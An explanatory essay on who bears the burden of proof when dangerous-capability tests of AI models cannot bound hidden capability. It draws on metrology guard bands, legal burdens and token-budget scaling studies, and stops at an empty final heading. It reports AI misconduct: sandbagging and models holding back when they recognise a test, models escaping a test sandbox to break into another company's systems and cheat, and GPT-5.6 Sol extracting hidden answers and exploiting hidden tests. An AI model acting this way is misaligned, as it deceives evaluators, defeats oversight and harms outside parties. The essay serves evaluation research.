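# Who bears the burden of proof when an AI model's hidden capability cannot be bounded

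## What a negative capability test shows, and who carries the remaining doubt

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or designing a pathogen. Developers and governments use these tests when deciding whether and how to release a model. They set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards or hold the model back, and compare the model's score with it. A score above the threshold is usually decisive, but when the score is below it, someone, perhaps a safety officer at the company or an official at a regulator, must still judge whether the model passes.

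A model that fails a test for a dangerous capability may still have that capability, because it may do far better with better instructions or software. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an old but strong example. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Project Naptime then gave the model a new scaffold, the surrounding software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. The same model then exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and 100% when it had several. An evaluator who set the limit at 50% and relied on the first test would have passed a model that could already score well above that limit.

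### Demonstrated and latent capability

Demonstrated capability is what a model achieved in the tests that evaluators ran. Latent capability is what the same model could achieve under the best elicitation that a relevant user or attacker could apply, where elicitation means the work of getting a model to show its best performance, through prompting, tools, further training or more computing time. The elicitation gap is the difference:

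latent capability = demonstrated capability + elicitation gap, with the gap at zero or above

The gap between latent and demonstrated capability cannot be negative. Demonstrated capability is the best result from the methods the evaluators tried. Latent capability is the best result from all the methods open to relevant users, including the developer's own staff. Those methods include every one the evaluators tried, so their best result is at least as good. When the gap is greater than zero, the evaluators have under-elicited the model.

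Much depends on which attackers count as "relevant". Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but might not match a state, whose abilities are partly secret. If the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the trained model) leak, or the developer publishes them, attackers can work with the model in much the same way as evaluators. One model therefore has a different latent capability for each kind of attacker, so a threshold must specify the attacker to be usable.

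Researchers disagree about whether testing can set an upper limit on a model's hidden capability. Barnett and Thiergart say it cannot, because no principled method exists for telling whether evaluators have got the best out of a model. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* offers a more hopeful case, in which a red team (a group that plays the attacker) stands in for the people the developer fears. A hundred full-time contractors outnumber the likely pool of lone terrorists and are probably more skilled, so what the contractors cannot get out of the model, the terrorists probably cannot either. The argument holds only if the model and its surroundings stay fixed, and it fails for published weights, since no developer can hire a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community". The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Barnett and Thiergart also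 grant that, for misuse, evaluators need only consider what humans can elicit, though they doubt that present-day evaluators meet that standard.

### Where the gap comes from

The simplest cause is a token budget that is too small. The token budget limits how much text a model may read and produce during a task, and a model that runs out halfway can get the same mark as one that could not start.

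Poor tools or prompts can lower a score just as much. The clearest recent figures come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that does not test dangerous capabilities. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software around a model) and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Astra still scored 96.7% in the second harness with its reasoning effort set to none, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, so extra thinking does not explain the difference. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made a similar claim about an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was describing its own product,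 but ARC Prize's figures for Astra make the claim easier to believe. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites 2024 work by the evaluation group METR in which the choice of elicitation made a much larger difference than the choice of model version on certain tasks.

A model may also have the general ability to do a task but lack specific training in it, which an attacker with the means could supply. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to anticipate this by playing the attacker and training a model for particular dangerous fields, with tools and extra computing effort. Developers also train models to decline dangerous requests, and a model that declines scores nothing on a task it may be able to do well. In the same study, the researchers found that an adversary could train the refusals away without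 harming the model's capabilities.

Sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on a test, is the most awkward of the causes because it can depend on the test itself. A model might do badly only on the tasks that matter most to the evaluators. Further training may bring out a hidden ability when humans can supply examples of good performance, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that no such examples exist for skills that no human has. Redwood Research adds the more mundane possibility that a model imitates how a human would do a task when a very un-humanlike strategy would work better.

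### Why the error runs one way

All of these causes push a score down, so a test result is a lower bound on capability. A success proves that the model can do the task, at least under those conditions, but the model may also be capable of tasks it failed. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) takes the same view of the field as a whole, stating that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability".

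The exception is when the answers were in the model's training data or the model found them during the test, because the score can then be too high. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for dangerous-capability tests, therefore requires reporting on such contamination before any score is read as capability. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They obtained information there that helped them cheat, according to the preliminary account that CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* relays. The score from such a run is worthless, but the break-in itself demonstrates considerable cyber capability.

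The equation above therefore assumes that someone has already checked for cheating. Cheating is the lesser worry for a model below the threshold, since removing the unearned marks only lowers its score further. Luck in the choice of questions can also raise or lower a score, but this is ordinary sampling error, which standard statistical methods can handle.

The one-way error concerns capability on the tested task, and inferring real-world harm from that capability can err in either direction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that chemical and biological evaluations mostly test single tools, while a real project might combine several, and finds it unclear whether the results under- or overestimate risk. There may also be no gap between measured and actual capability. Limits on testing create uncertainty, but as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes, they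 do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists.

### Risk and uncertainty

If someone knew how big elicitation gaps usually are, the decision would be fairly routine, but this may not be the kind of quantity anyone can know. The economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) distinguishes risk, where the outcome is unknown but the odds are known, from uncertainty, where the odds are unknown too. Knight's example of risk is a champagne producer who cannot tell which bottles will burst, but knows that nearly the same share bursts every year and includes the loss in the price, along with labour and materials. Fire insurance also turns building owners' losses into a regular cost, by pooling many owners.

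A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory makes the best estimate he can, and he may feel quite sure of it. But there is no set of sufficiently similar decisions that would show how often such estimates turn out wrong. Knight reserves the word "uncertainty" for this kind of doubt, to which no well-founded probability can be attached. Later writers call it Knightian uncertainty.

Knight did not think that the line was sharp. Nothing is wholly unique, and it is "always possible to form classes if the bars are let down". Naptime's first attempt added 66 percentage points and the second harness added 37 for Astra, so with a few dozen more cases one could publish an average gap. But it is hard to see what that average would describe, because the cases differ in model, task and tools. Worse, they include only gaps that somebody managed to close, which leaves out any that need a method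 nobody has thought of yet and any hidden by successful sandbagging. Part of the gap may well be measurable, but a new model's whole gap looks more like Knight's factory example than his champagne example.

### The two parts of a burden of proof

Courts often have to decide questions that the evidence leaves open, and they use the burden of proof to do so. It determines who must produce evidence, which lawyers call the burden of production, and who loses if the evidence does not settle the question, which they call the burden of persuasion. The two burdens can fall on different parties. In some American jurisdictions, a defendant who pleads self-defence must first produce some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove it. The dictionary definition in New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* covers the situation in which "the answer is simply too difficult to find", a phrase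 that describes the elicitation gap rather well.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) shows how much the burden of persuasion can matter. The parents of a boy with learning disabilities rejected the schooling that their district offered and wanted it to pay for a private school. An administrative judge found the evidence close, placed the burden on the parents, and ruled for the district. After a federal court held that the burden belonged to the district, the same judge reconsidered, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court then placed the burden on the party seeking relief, which in this case was the parents.

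The U.S. Supreme Court also remarked that very few cases end with the evidence evenly balanced, so judges seldom need the burden of persuasion to break a tie. The burden is likely to decide far more disputes over capability tests, because a score below the threshold routinely leaves the question open when no one can bound how far the model's true capability exceeds that score. The Court's ordinary rule, which places the burden on the party seeking relief, is hard to apply here because the developer could be seen as seeking relief by asking to release a model, or the regulator by asking to restrict one.

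### One score, two verdicts

Suppose the threshold is solving 50% of a set of cyber-attack exercises, and a model solves 40%. Evaluators have ruled out leaked answers and used sensible prompts and tools, but nobody can show whether the gap between the model's score and its actual capability is smaller or larger than ten points.

When a model scores 40% on the test and neither side has evidence of whether its latent capability reaches 50%, the result depends on who bears the burden of proof. The model passes if the regulator must show that latent capability reaches 50%, and fails if the developer must show that it stays below 50%. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* describes the same pattern in lawsuits, where the side with the burden loses when no evidence on a point comes in.

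A regulator with the burden of proof could meet it with one honest run at 55%. But if Barnett and Thiergart are right, a developer with the burden could fail to reach 50% in a thousand runs and still not have shown that the model can't reach it. Read strictly, a rule that puts the burden on the developer would never let any model pass, and it would give the developer no reason to test harder. Putting the burden on the regulator creates a worse incentive if the developer runs the tests. The developer then gains by running them badly, because every capability it fails to find counts as absent.

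Rule-writers have three ways to deal with this problem, and they can combine them. The first is a default presumption, a conclusion that stands until someone produces a specified kind of evidence against it. The second is to require evidence of elicitation effort, so that a pass depends on how hard the evaluators tried to draw out the capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework that ties this effort to the resources of the relevant attackers. The third is a safety margin, a distance kept between the measured value and the threshold to allow for error, whether or not anyone knows the error's size. The model that scored 40% fails with a margin of 15 points and passes with a margin of 5, and the test result provides no basis for choosing between them.

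## How the burden is allocated when measurement error is known, and where that method stops

Evaluators could easily choose between a margin of 5 points and one of 15 if they knew how far off their test usually is. Inspectors of ordinary goods know this about their instruments and have a standard way of turning it into a pass/fail rule. The main guide is OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), which measurement scientists call JCGM 106 after the joint committee that wrote it. This approach is an obvious model for capability tests, but under-elicitation violates conditions that the method requires.

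### Tolerance limits and acceptance limits

The method uses two limits. The tolerance limit applies to the true value of a quantity. In one of the guide's examples, waste water may contain at most 10 nanograms of mercury per litre. The inspector cannot observe the true concentration directly and has only an instrument reading, so the rule also needs an acceptance limit, which applies to the reading. The guard band is the distance between the two limits.

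The simplest rule sets both limits at the same value, here 10. If errors are as likely to be high as low, a sample that reads exactly 10 has about a 50% chance of being over the limit, but the inspector still accepts it. Metrologists call this "simple acceptance" or "shared risk", because the producer and the user share the consequences of mistakes. An inspector who wants to accept fewer bad samples can lower the acceptance limit, say to 8, and reject everything that reads above it.

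A lower acceptance limit also rejects more good samples. OIML's guide defines consumer's risk as the probability of accepting an item that breaks the limit, and producer's risk as the probability of rejecting one that meets it. With a capability threshold, the consumer's risk is that a developer releases a model over the threshold, and the producer's risk is that the developer holds back a model under it. The labels fit a little awkwardly, since most of the people a dangerous model could harm are not its consumers. Measurement alone cannot settle how to balance the two risks, and the guide treats the choice as a business or policy decision.

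Sometimes the acceptance limit belongs on the other side of the tolerance limit. Police may have to defend a speeding ticket in court, so they want strong evidence that the driver was speeding. The guide gives the example of a radar with a standard uncertainty (the standard deviation of the possible true values around the reading) of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a limit of 100 km/h, the police should issue a ticket only when the reading is about 107 km/h or higher.

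### Who carries the error

A reading of 104 km/h would lead to a different verdict if drivers had to prove that they had kept to the limit. ISO's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2017), a standard for machined parts cited as ISO 14253-1, sets the default rule that "the measurement uncertainty always counts against the party who is verifying conformity or nonconformity". The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Geometrical Product Specifications (GPS)* (2023) reproduces the standard's full text unchanged. A supplier who wants to show that a part meets the specification has to count the uncertainty against its own claim, and so does a customer who wants to show that the part fails. Hiring an outside laboratory does not shift this burden. The rule applies only if the two parties have not agreed otherwise beforehand.

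Under this rule, the developer and the regulator each bear the burden of proof for their own claims. The U.S. Supreme Court's rule would instead require deciding which of them is seeking relief.

Suppose that a capability test worked like a good instrument. The limit is 10, higher readings mean more danger, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard uncertainty of 1. Both sides need 95% confidence, which is ISO's default. In a normal distribution, 95% of the probability lies below a point 1.64 standard uncertainties above the centre, so each side needs a reading at least that far from the limit:

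developer proves compliance: reading of at most 10 − (1.64 × 1) = 8.36

regulator proves a breach: reading of at least 10 + (1.64 × 1) = 11.64

ISO rounds the factor to 1.65, which moves each figure by 0.01.

| Reading | Probability that the true value is within the limit | Developer must prove compliance | Simple acceptance | Regulator must prove a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 98% | pass | pass | pass |
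| 9.0 | 84% | fail | pass | pass |
| 10.5 | 31% | fail | fail | pass |
| 12.0 | 2% | fail | fail | fail |

Between 8.36 and 11.64, a range ISO calls the uncertainty zone, neither side can prove its claim, so the outcome depends only on who bears the burden of proof. The item is rejected if someone had to prove that it conforms, and accepted if someone had to prove that it does not. A reseller can therefore be unable to prove to its customer that a part is good or to its supplier that the same part is bad. A company that builds a product on another developer's model could end up in much the same position.

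Better measurement narrows the zone, which gives whoever bears the burden a good reason to improve the test. If the developer halves the standard uncertainty to 0.5, the acceptance limit rises from 8.36 to 9.18, and a reading of 9 becomes a pass.

### The conditions that under-elicitation breaks

OIML's guide applies only under three conditions. The item must have a single scalar quantity, a property that one number can express, with an essentially unique true value. The inspector must describe their knowledge of that value with a probability distribution, or at least with a best estimate and an interval of known probability. The inspector must also have corrected for all recognised and significant systematic effects, which are errors that push readings the same way each time.

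Capability tests have trouble meeting the first condition even before elicitation is considered. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) notes that capability thresholds can be fairly abstract, so evaluators have to measure them through proxy tasks. For example, evaluators can test whether a model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen, because nobody can check whether the amateur could really build a bioweapon with its help. A rule can restore a single number by specifying one test and one kind of attacker, but that number is then a weaker measure of the real harm. Under-elicitation adds another difficulty, because latent capability depends on the available elicitation methods, and people keep inventing new ones. Unlike a steel part, whose length doesn't depend on the quality of the micrometer, a model with fixed weights may gain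 five points when someone publishes a better scaffold.

The condition on systematic effects fails outright, because evaluators recognise under-elicitation as a systematic effect but do not know how much to add back. A laboratory can find the size of such an effect by measuring something whose value it already knows. In another of the guide's examples, a laboratory that screens animals for the steroid nandrolone adds a known amount to ten clean samples and measures them. If every reading came out 0.3 units too low, the laboratory could add 0.3 to later results. Evaluators cannot do the same because they have no model whose full latent capability they know. They can hide an ability in a model and try to recover it, but this shows only how well they find abilities hidden in that way.

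Evaluators could treat the gap as one more source of uncertainty and give it a probability distribution too. In JCGM 106 a distribution expresses belief, so a poorly known quantity gets a wide one. ISO also accepts asymmetric intervals, so an error in one direction is no obstacle in itself. But the verdict would then depend on which distribution the evaluators chose.

If elicitation gaps follow an exponential distribution, in which small gaps are common and large ones rare, 95% of them are smaller than three times the mean. Leaving sampling error aside, the model that scored 40% against a threshold of 50% would then pass if the mean gap were 3 points, because one could be 95% confident that its latent capability was below 49%. With a mean gap of 4 points, the bound would rise to 52% and the model would fail. The known gaps, which include ones of 37 and 66 points, are too few and too mixed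 to distinguish a mean of 3 from a mean of 4, or even to show that the distribution is exponential.

OIML's guide does mention "completeness uncertainty", which looks more like the elicitation gap. Reliability engineers use the term for contributions to a risk that nobody has analysed, and an elicitation method that nobody has thought of seems to be one. The term appears in a note on setting tolerance limits, and the guide sets it aside as unrelated to measurement uncertainty.

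JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) describes a proposal to define measurement uncertainty more broadly, as the doubt about a value that remains after a measurement. This definition would arguably cover the elicitation gap. Two-thirds of the roughly 450 people who gave their opinion at a webinar were in favour, but the working group on vocabulary kept the existing mathematical definition in its latest draft. Even with the broader definition, a guard band could not be calculated for the elicitation gap, because the calculation needs a number.

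A guard band that allowed for under-elicitation would have to cover the largest gap the model could have:

acceptance limit = threshold − largest possible gap − (1.64 × standard uncertainty)

Nobody knows the middle term. Project Naptime found a 66-point gap, and a band that wide below a 50% threshold would fail every model, including one that solved nothing. *Safety Cases* (2024) calls for a "large margin of safety" because later scaffolds may make a model more capable, but no known error determines the size of that margin, so it needs a different kind of argument.

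The method works much better for a regulator who must prove a breach. Under-elicitation cannot make a score too high, so once someone has ruled out cheating, the regulator needs a guard band for sampling error only. The uncertainty zone therefore reaches a little way above the threshold and an unknown distance below it. The incentive to measure well also changes. A factory that measures its waste water more precisely gets a narrower guard band, but a developer that elicits more skilfully gets a higher score, closer to the threshold, with no formula to narrow the band in return.

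### Sampling error and the meaning of zero

The method does work for sampling error, the luck in the choice of tasks. Suppose the 40% comes from 100 independent tasks. For a model right at the 50% threshold, the standard uncertainty of the score would be 5 points, so the guard band is about 8 points, the acceptance limit is about 42%, and a score of 40% passes. With 1,000 tasks, the band shrinks to less than 3 points and the pass looks safer, although the extra tasks do not show how the model would score with a better scaffold. Barnett and Thiergart similarly argue that a score supports statistical predictions about further tasks from the same set, but that real-world tasks do not come from a standard set.

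If a model fails 59 independent attempts in a row, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its success rate is below 5%. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all 59 with a probability of 0.95 to the power of 59, or 4.8%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 failures in a row, since 0.99 to the power of 299 is also just under 5%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same bounds. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the reasoning to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?"

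A bound of 1% may not be very reassuring. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker who can make 299 independent attempts and see which one worked has a 95% chance of at least one success. Detecting rarer failures takes much larger tests. Kaur calculates that if a model gave a harmful answer once in a thousand prompts, AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts, would reveal no harmful answers 59% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take about 3,000 prompts.

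The 95% in these examples is a convention, and a regulator could instead derive the standard of proof from the costs of the two mistakes. Suppose the regulator thinks harm rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely, and regards an unsafe release as a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay. Kaur calculates that the regulator should require 915 clean trials before allowing release. If both rates are a hundred times smaller, the number rises to 92,097.

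*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi), a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, develops a general test for claims that a model lacks a capability. An evaluator sets a success rate that would be unsafe, runs independent trials, and checks whether the successes are few enough to conclude that the true rate is lower. The burden of proof is on whoever claims that the capability is absent. With 20 trials and an unsafe rate of 5%, even zero successes would not be enough, because a model with a true rate of exactly 5% would fail all 20 more than a third of the time.

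Their power curves cover the opposite mistake, failing a model that deserves to pass. The power of a test is the probability that it clears such a model, and a rule that requires 59 failures out of 59 has rather low power. A model with a true success rate of 1%, well under the 5% limit, would satisfy that rule only 55% of the time. The producer's risk is therefore 45%, even though the statistics are correct.

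Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer a sequential test, in which the evaluator looks at the evidence as it comes in and stops once there is enough. This takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. Testing several capabilities at once takes more trials for each one. An evaluator who accepts a 5% chance of error on each of ten capabilities could have about a 40% chance of wrongly clearing at least one. The Bonferroni correction, one of two corrections they adapt, divides the 5% by ten, which raises the number of clean trials needed for each capability from 59 to 104.

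Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these tools to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were statistically underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The evidence for some claims that a capability is absent is therefore too weak, even if the elicitation was perfect.

Studies that compare people who have a model's help with people who do not can have a similar problem when they report "no significant difference". An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that the model makes no difference, so a small or noisy study favours the developer. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends equivalence tests, which reverse the burden. Researchers state in advance how large an effect they could tolerate, and must then show that the true effect is smaller.

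All these figures assume independent trials, but the prompts in a test set are often related. Test developers tend to write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others. If prompts come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, then by the standard correction that Kaur applies, 299 prompts are equivalent to roughly 157 independent ones. When an expert tries a hundred prompts in one session and adapts each to the last reply, the whole session counts as one trial.

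### A bound for the elicitation that was used

Even with 299 perfectly independent failures, the 1% bound applies only to this model with the same prompts, scaffold, token budget and scoring method. Kaur argues that a harm rate is not a property of the model, because changing the procedure can change the rate while the model stays the same. If the evaluators in the Naptime case had repeated their first test on ten thousand similar flaws, they would have had a very narrow interval around 5%, far below the later result of 71%.

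Kaur expresses the point with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is safe. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. Suppose the question is whether any elicitation could produce a certain harmful output, and such outputs are rare under the test's prompts. A test that finds no harmful output then has a ratio of about 1 however many prompts it contains, because a capable model would probably produce none either. A single successful elicitation that others can reproduce has a ratio of 100 if the procedure raises a false alarm one time in a hundred.

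Skilled red teams can provide stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, that result is nine times as probable for a safe model as for a dangerous one. Kaur calculates that a passive benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence if the dangerous model gave a harmful answer once in a thousand prompts and the safe one half as often. But someone has to establish the 90% by running the same campaign against a reference model known to have the capability. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their methods succeed on them. Even a reported rate could mislead, because a new model that recognises the test and holds back would be harder to expose than the reference model.

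## Separating the measurable part of the gap from the part with no bound

An evaluator who cannot measure the whole elicitation gap can still measure parts of it by changing one input to the test, such as the token budget, while holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the score rises. *AutoDataBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can write training tasks for other models at a chosen level of difficulty, did this with the time limit. With 45 minutes per task, the agent Kimi K3 scored only 0.06 on one of the three task suites, which could have meant that it lacked either the skill or the time. The researchers then allowed 180 minutes and kept the target model, grading rubrics and scoring the same. The suite with the lowest score gained the most, because the agent now had time to try its drafts on the target model and adjust them. A very low score is therefore no evidence that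 the gap is small.

Evaluators can vary tools and training in the same way, but neither has a natural scale. Doubling a token budget is a definite step, whereas it's hard to say what doubling the quality of a scaffold would mean. Project Naptime's large gain, for instance, doesn't show how good the next scaffold might be. For training, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the later version completed a simulated attack called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, when no model had completed it before. Two versions of a model can differ in many ways at once, so the result shows that more training can matter but not how much more capability it could add.

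The token budget is also the easiest input to study, because one set of long runs covers all the smaller budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), AISI's main study of the subject, recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded. The score at a budget of one million tokens is then the share of runs that had succeeded by that point. The same calculation gives the score at any other budget up to the cap.

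### What larger token budgets bring out

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that AISI ran alongside Irregular, an AI security company, on models released through November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. They found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, the models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as failures.

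Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 5.4 points per doubling, and at the same rate the model would reach 50% at around 660 million tokens. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. If the cost rose in proportion, a run thirteen times as long would cost about $130 on average and at most about $800, which many criminals could afford. This calculation assumes that the trend continues well beyond the data, but a rule-writer who saw only the 5% figure would not have known to ask how success changes with a larger budget.

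AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to attack in many steps. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded no completions. McFadyen and colleagues followed five models on this range up to 100 million tokens, and three were still improving at that point.

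The token budget can also determine whether a model crosses a threshold stated as a time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes with a given reliability. AISI estimates that the best models' 80% horizon on its narrow cyber tasks is roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. If a rule set the threshold at one working day, these models would cross it only with the larger budget.

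The 14-hour estimate is shaky, though. In May 2026 the longest task in AISI's suite took 12 hours and only six tasks took eight hours or more, so unless AISI has since added longer ones, the estimate exceeds the length of any task it tested. AISI keeps the 2.5-million cap for its published trend partly because, without it, models succeed too often for a horizon to be calculated.

To see how far this holds outside cyber-attacks, McFadyen and colleagues gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five other benchmarks. All the models used the same simple scaffold, which condensed long histories and let them submit up to 999 answers. Each model attempted every task ten times. In five attempts it received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other five it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved.

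| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Models still improving at the larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | one of six, or two with feedback |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | all six |
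| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | some |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | none |

HealthBench is the exception. All six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget more than 600 times as large added almost nothing. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. If so, cyber capabilities would be harder to evaluate, because a model can usually check at once whether an attack has worked.

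The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets are already large. AISI reports an improvement of about 25% on them when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The averages also hide large differences between models, especially on FrontierMath, where the sample had only twelve problems.

### Why the gap can widen with newer models

Until about November 2025, a modest cap on tokens did little harm. Models lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned poorly over long tasks, so a larger budget mostly just increased the cost. Newer models have less trouble with these things and can use extra tokens to succeed more often. On FrontierMath, for example, McFadyen and colleagues found that the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving up to larger budgets.

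They also split progress between generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs, reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how many tokens it needs for them. Newer models had greater reach on every benchmark in this analysis and better reliability on all but HealthBench, but their efficiency improved less consistently. Because newer models have mainly learned to do harder tasks, many of which need long runs, a fixed budget can miss more of their capability with each generation. It would capture more if they had mainly become more efficient.

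Long tasks make this worse because they need more tokens. AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, and found that the tokens needed grow with the time a human would take, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a human ten times as long therefore takes an agent roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones only the newest models could have finished. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

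Other parts of the gap seem to be shrinking. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from the ten runs. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did better with one long run. An evaluator who uses the gap measured on an older model to correct a new model's score could therefore correct too much or too little, depending on which input the correction is for.

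### When the demonstrated score is itself in doubt

All of these comparisons assume that evaluators know what the model achieved under the conditions they used. That was unclear in METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR measures how reliably a model completes more than 100 coding tasks that take humans between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

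The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Counting the attempts as failures suits a lower bound because it gives the model no credit for shortcuts. But an attempt that takes a shortcut does not show whether the model could have done the task honestly, so counting it as a failure may hide real ability and enlarge the elicitation gap. Discarding the attempts avoids this problem but leaves no data on several of the most informative long tasks. With a threshold of 50 hours, the model would pass under the first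 treatment and fail under the other two.

More tokens would not resolve this, although better tests might. METR believes prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how much a model cheats, so an evaluator could close the loopholes, change the instructions and run the tasks again. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and did not meet OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other benchmark scores. The conclusion may well be right, but those scores came from OpenAI, which wanted the model to pass.

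### What a plateau proves

Suppose that the demonstrated score is sound and stops rising as the token budget grows. McFadyen and colleagues use a simple formula to decide whether a curve has reached such a plateau:

rate of gain at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) ÷ log₁₀(2)

Dividing the gain from the last doubling of the budget by log₁₀(2), about 0.30, gives the gain per tenfold increase. Anything below one percentage point counts as a plateau. If a model gains 0.2 points over the last doubling, its rate is about 0.7 points per tenfold increase. If it scores 48% and the threshold is 50%, it would need roughly a thousand times the budget to get there at that rate, and few attackers would pay for that. A rule can use such a plateau as evidence of an upper limit.

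The evidence for a plateau is weaker than the formula suggests. With 100 tasks and five runs at each, 0.2 points is a single extra success, and with a second one the curve would have counted as still rising. A plateau therefore needs repeated runs and its own error bar. The reason for a plateau matters too. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest of the five models both levelled off, probably because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was stuck near the bottom and Mythos Preview was already near the top.

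Even a well-measured plateau bounds only the gains from the input the evaluator varied while holding the others fixed. On Humanity's Last Exam, five of the six models levelled off when they got no feedback. When the software told them whether each answer was right, Claude Opus 4 was improving again at the largest budget tested. The models' average gain from repeated submissions rose from 9 points without feedback to 25 points with it. Many attackers get this kind of feedback automatically, since an exploit either opens the system or doesn't.

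The same pattern is stronger on HealthBench, which has both the flattest curve in the study and the largest gain from running attempts in parallel. Performance stays flat as tokens increase, but when McFadyen and colleagues split the budget over ten separate attempts, the share of cases with at least one passing attempt rose from 50% to 78%. Somebody still has to pick out the good attempt, so this gain matters mainly for users who can tell a good answer from a bad one.

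Evaluators should also check whether the model used the tokens it was allowed. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, the software stopped at least 92% of unsolved runs without feedback because the model kept giving much the same answer. Raising the token cap could not have helped those runs, because they never reached it. A scaffold that pushed the model to try something different might have done better, and the plateau is no evidence against that.

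### What stays unbounded

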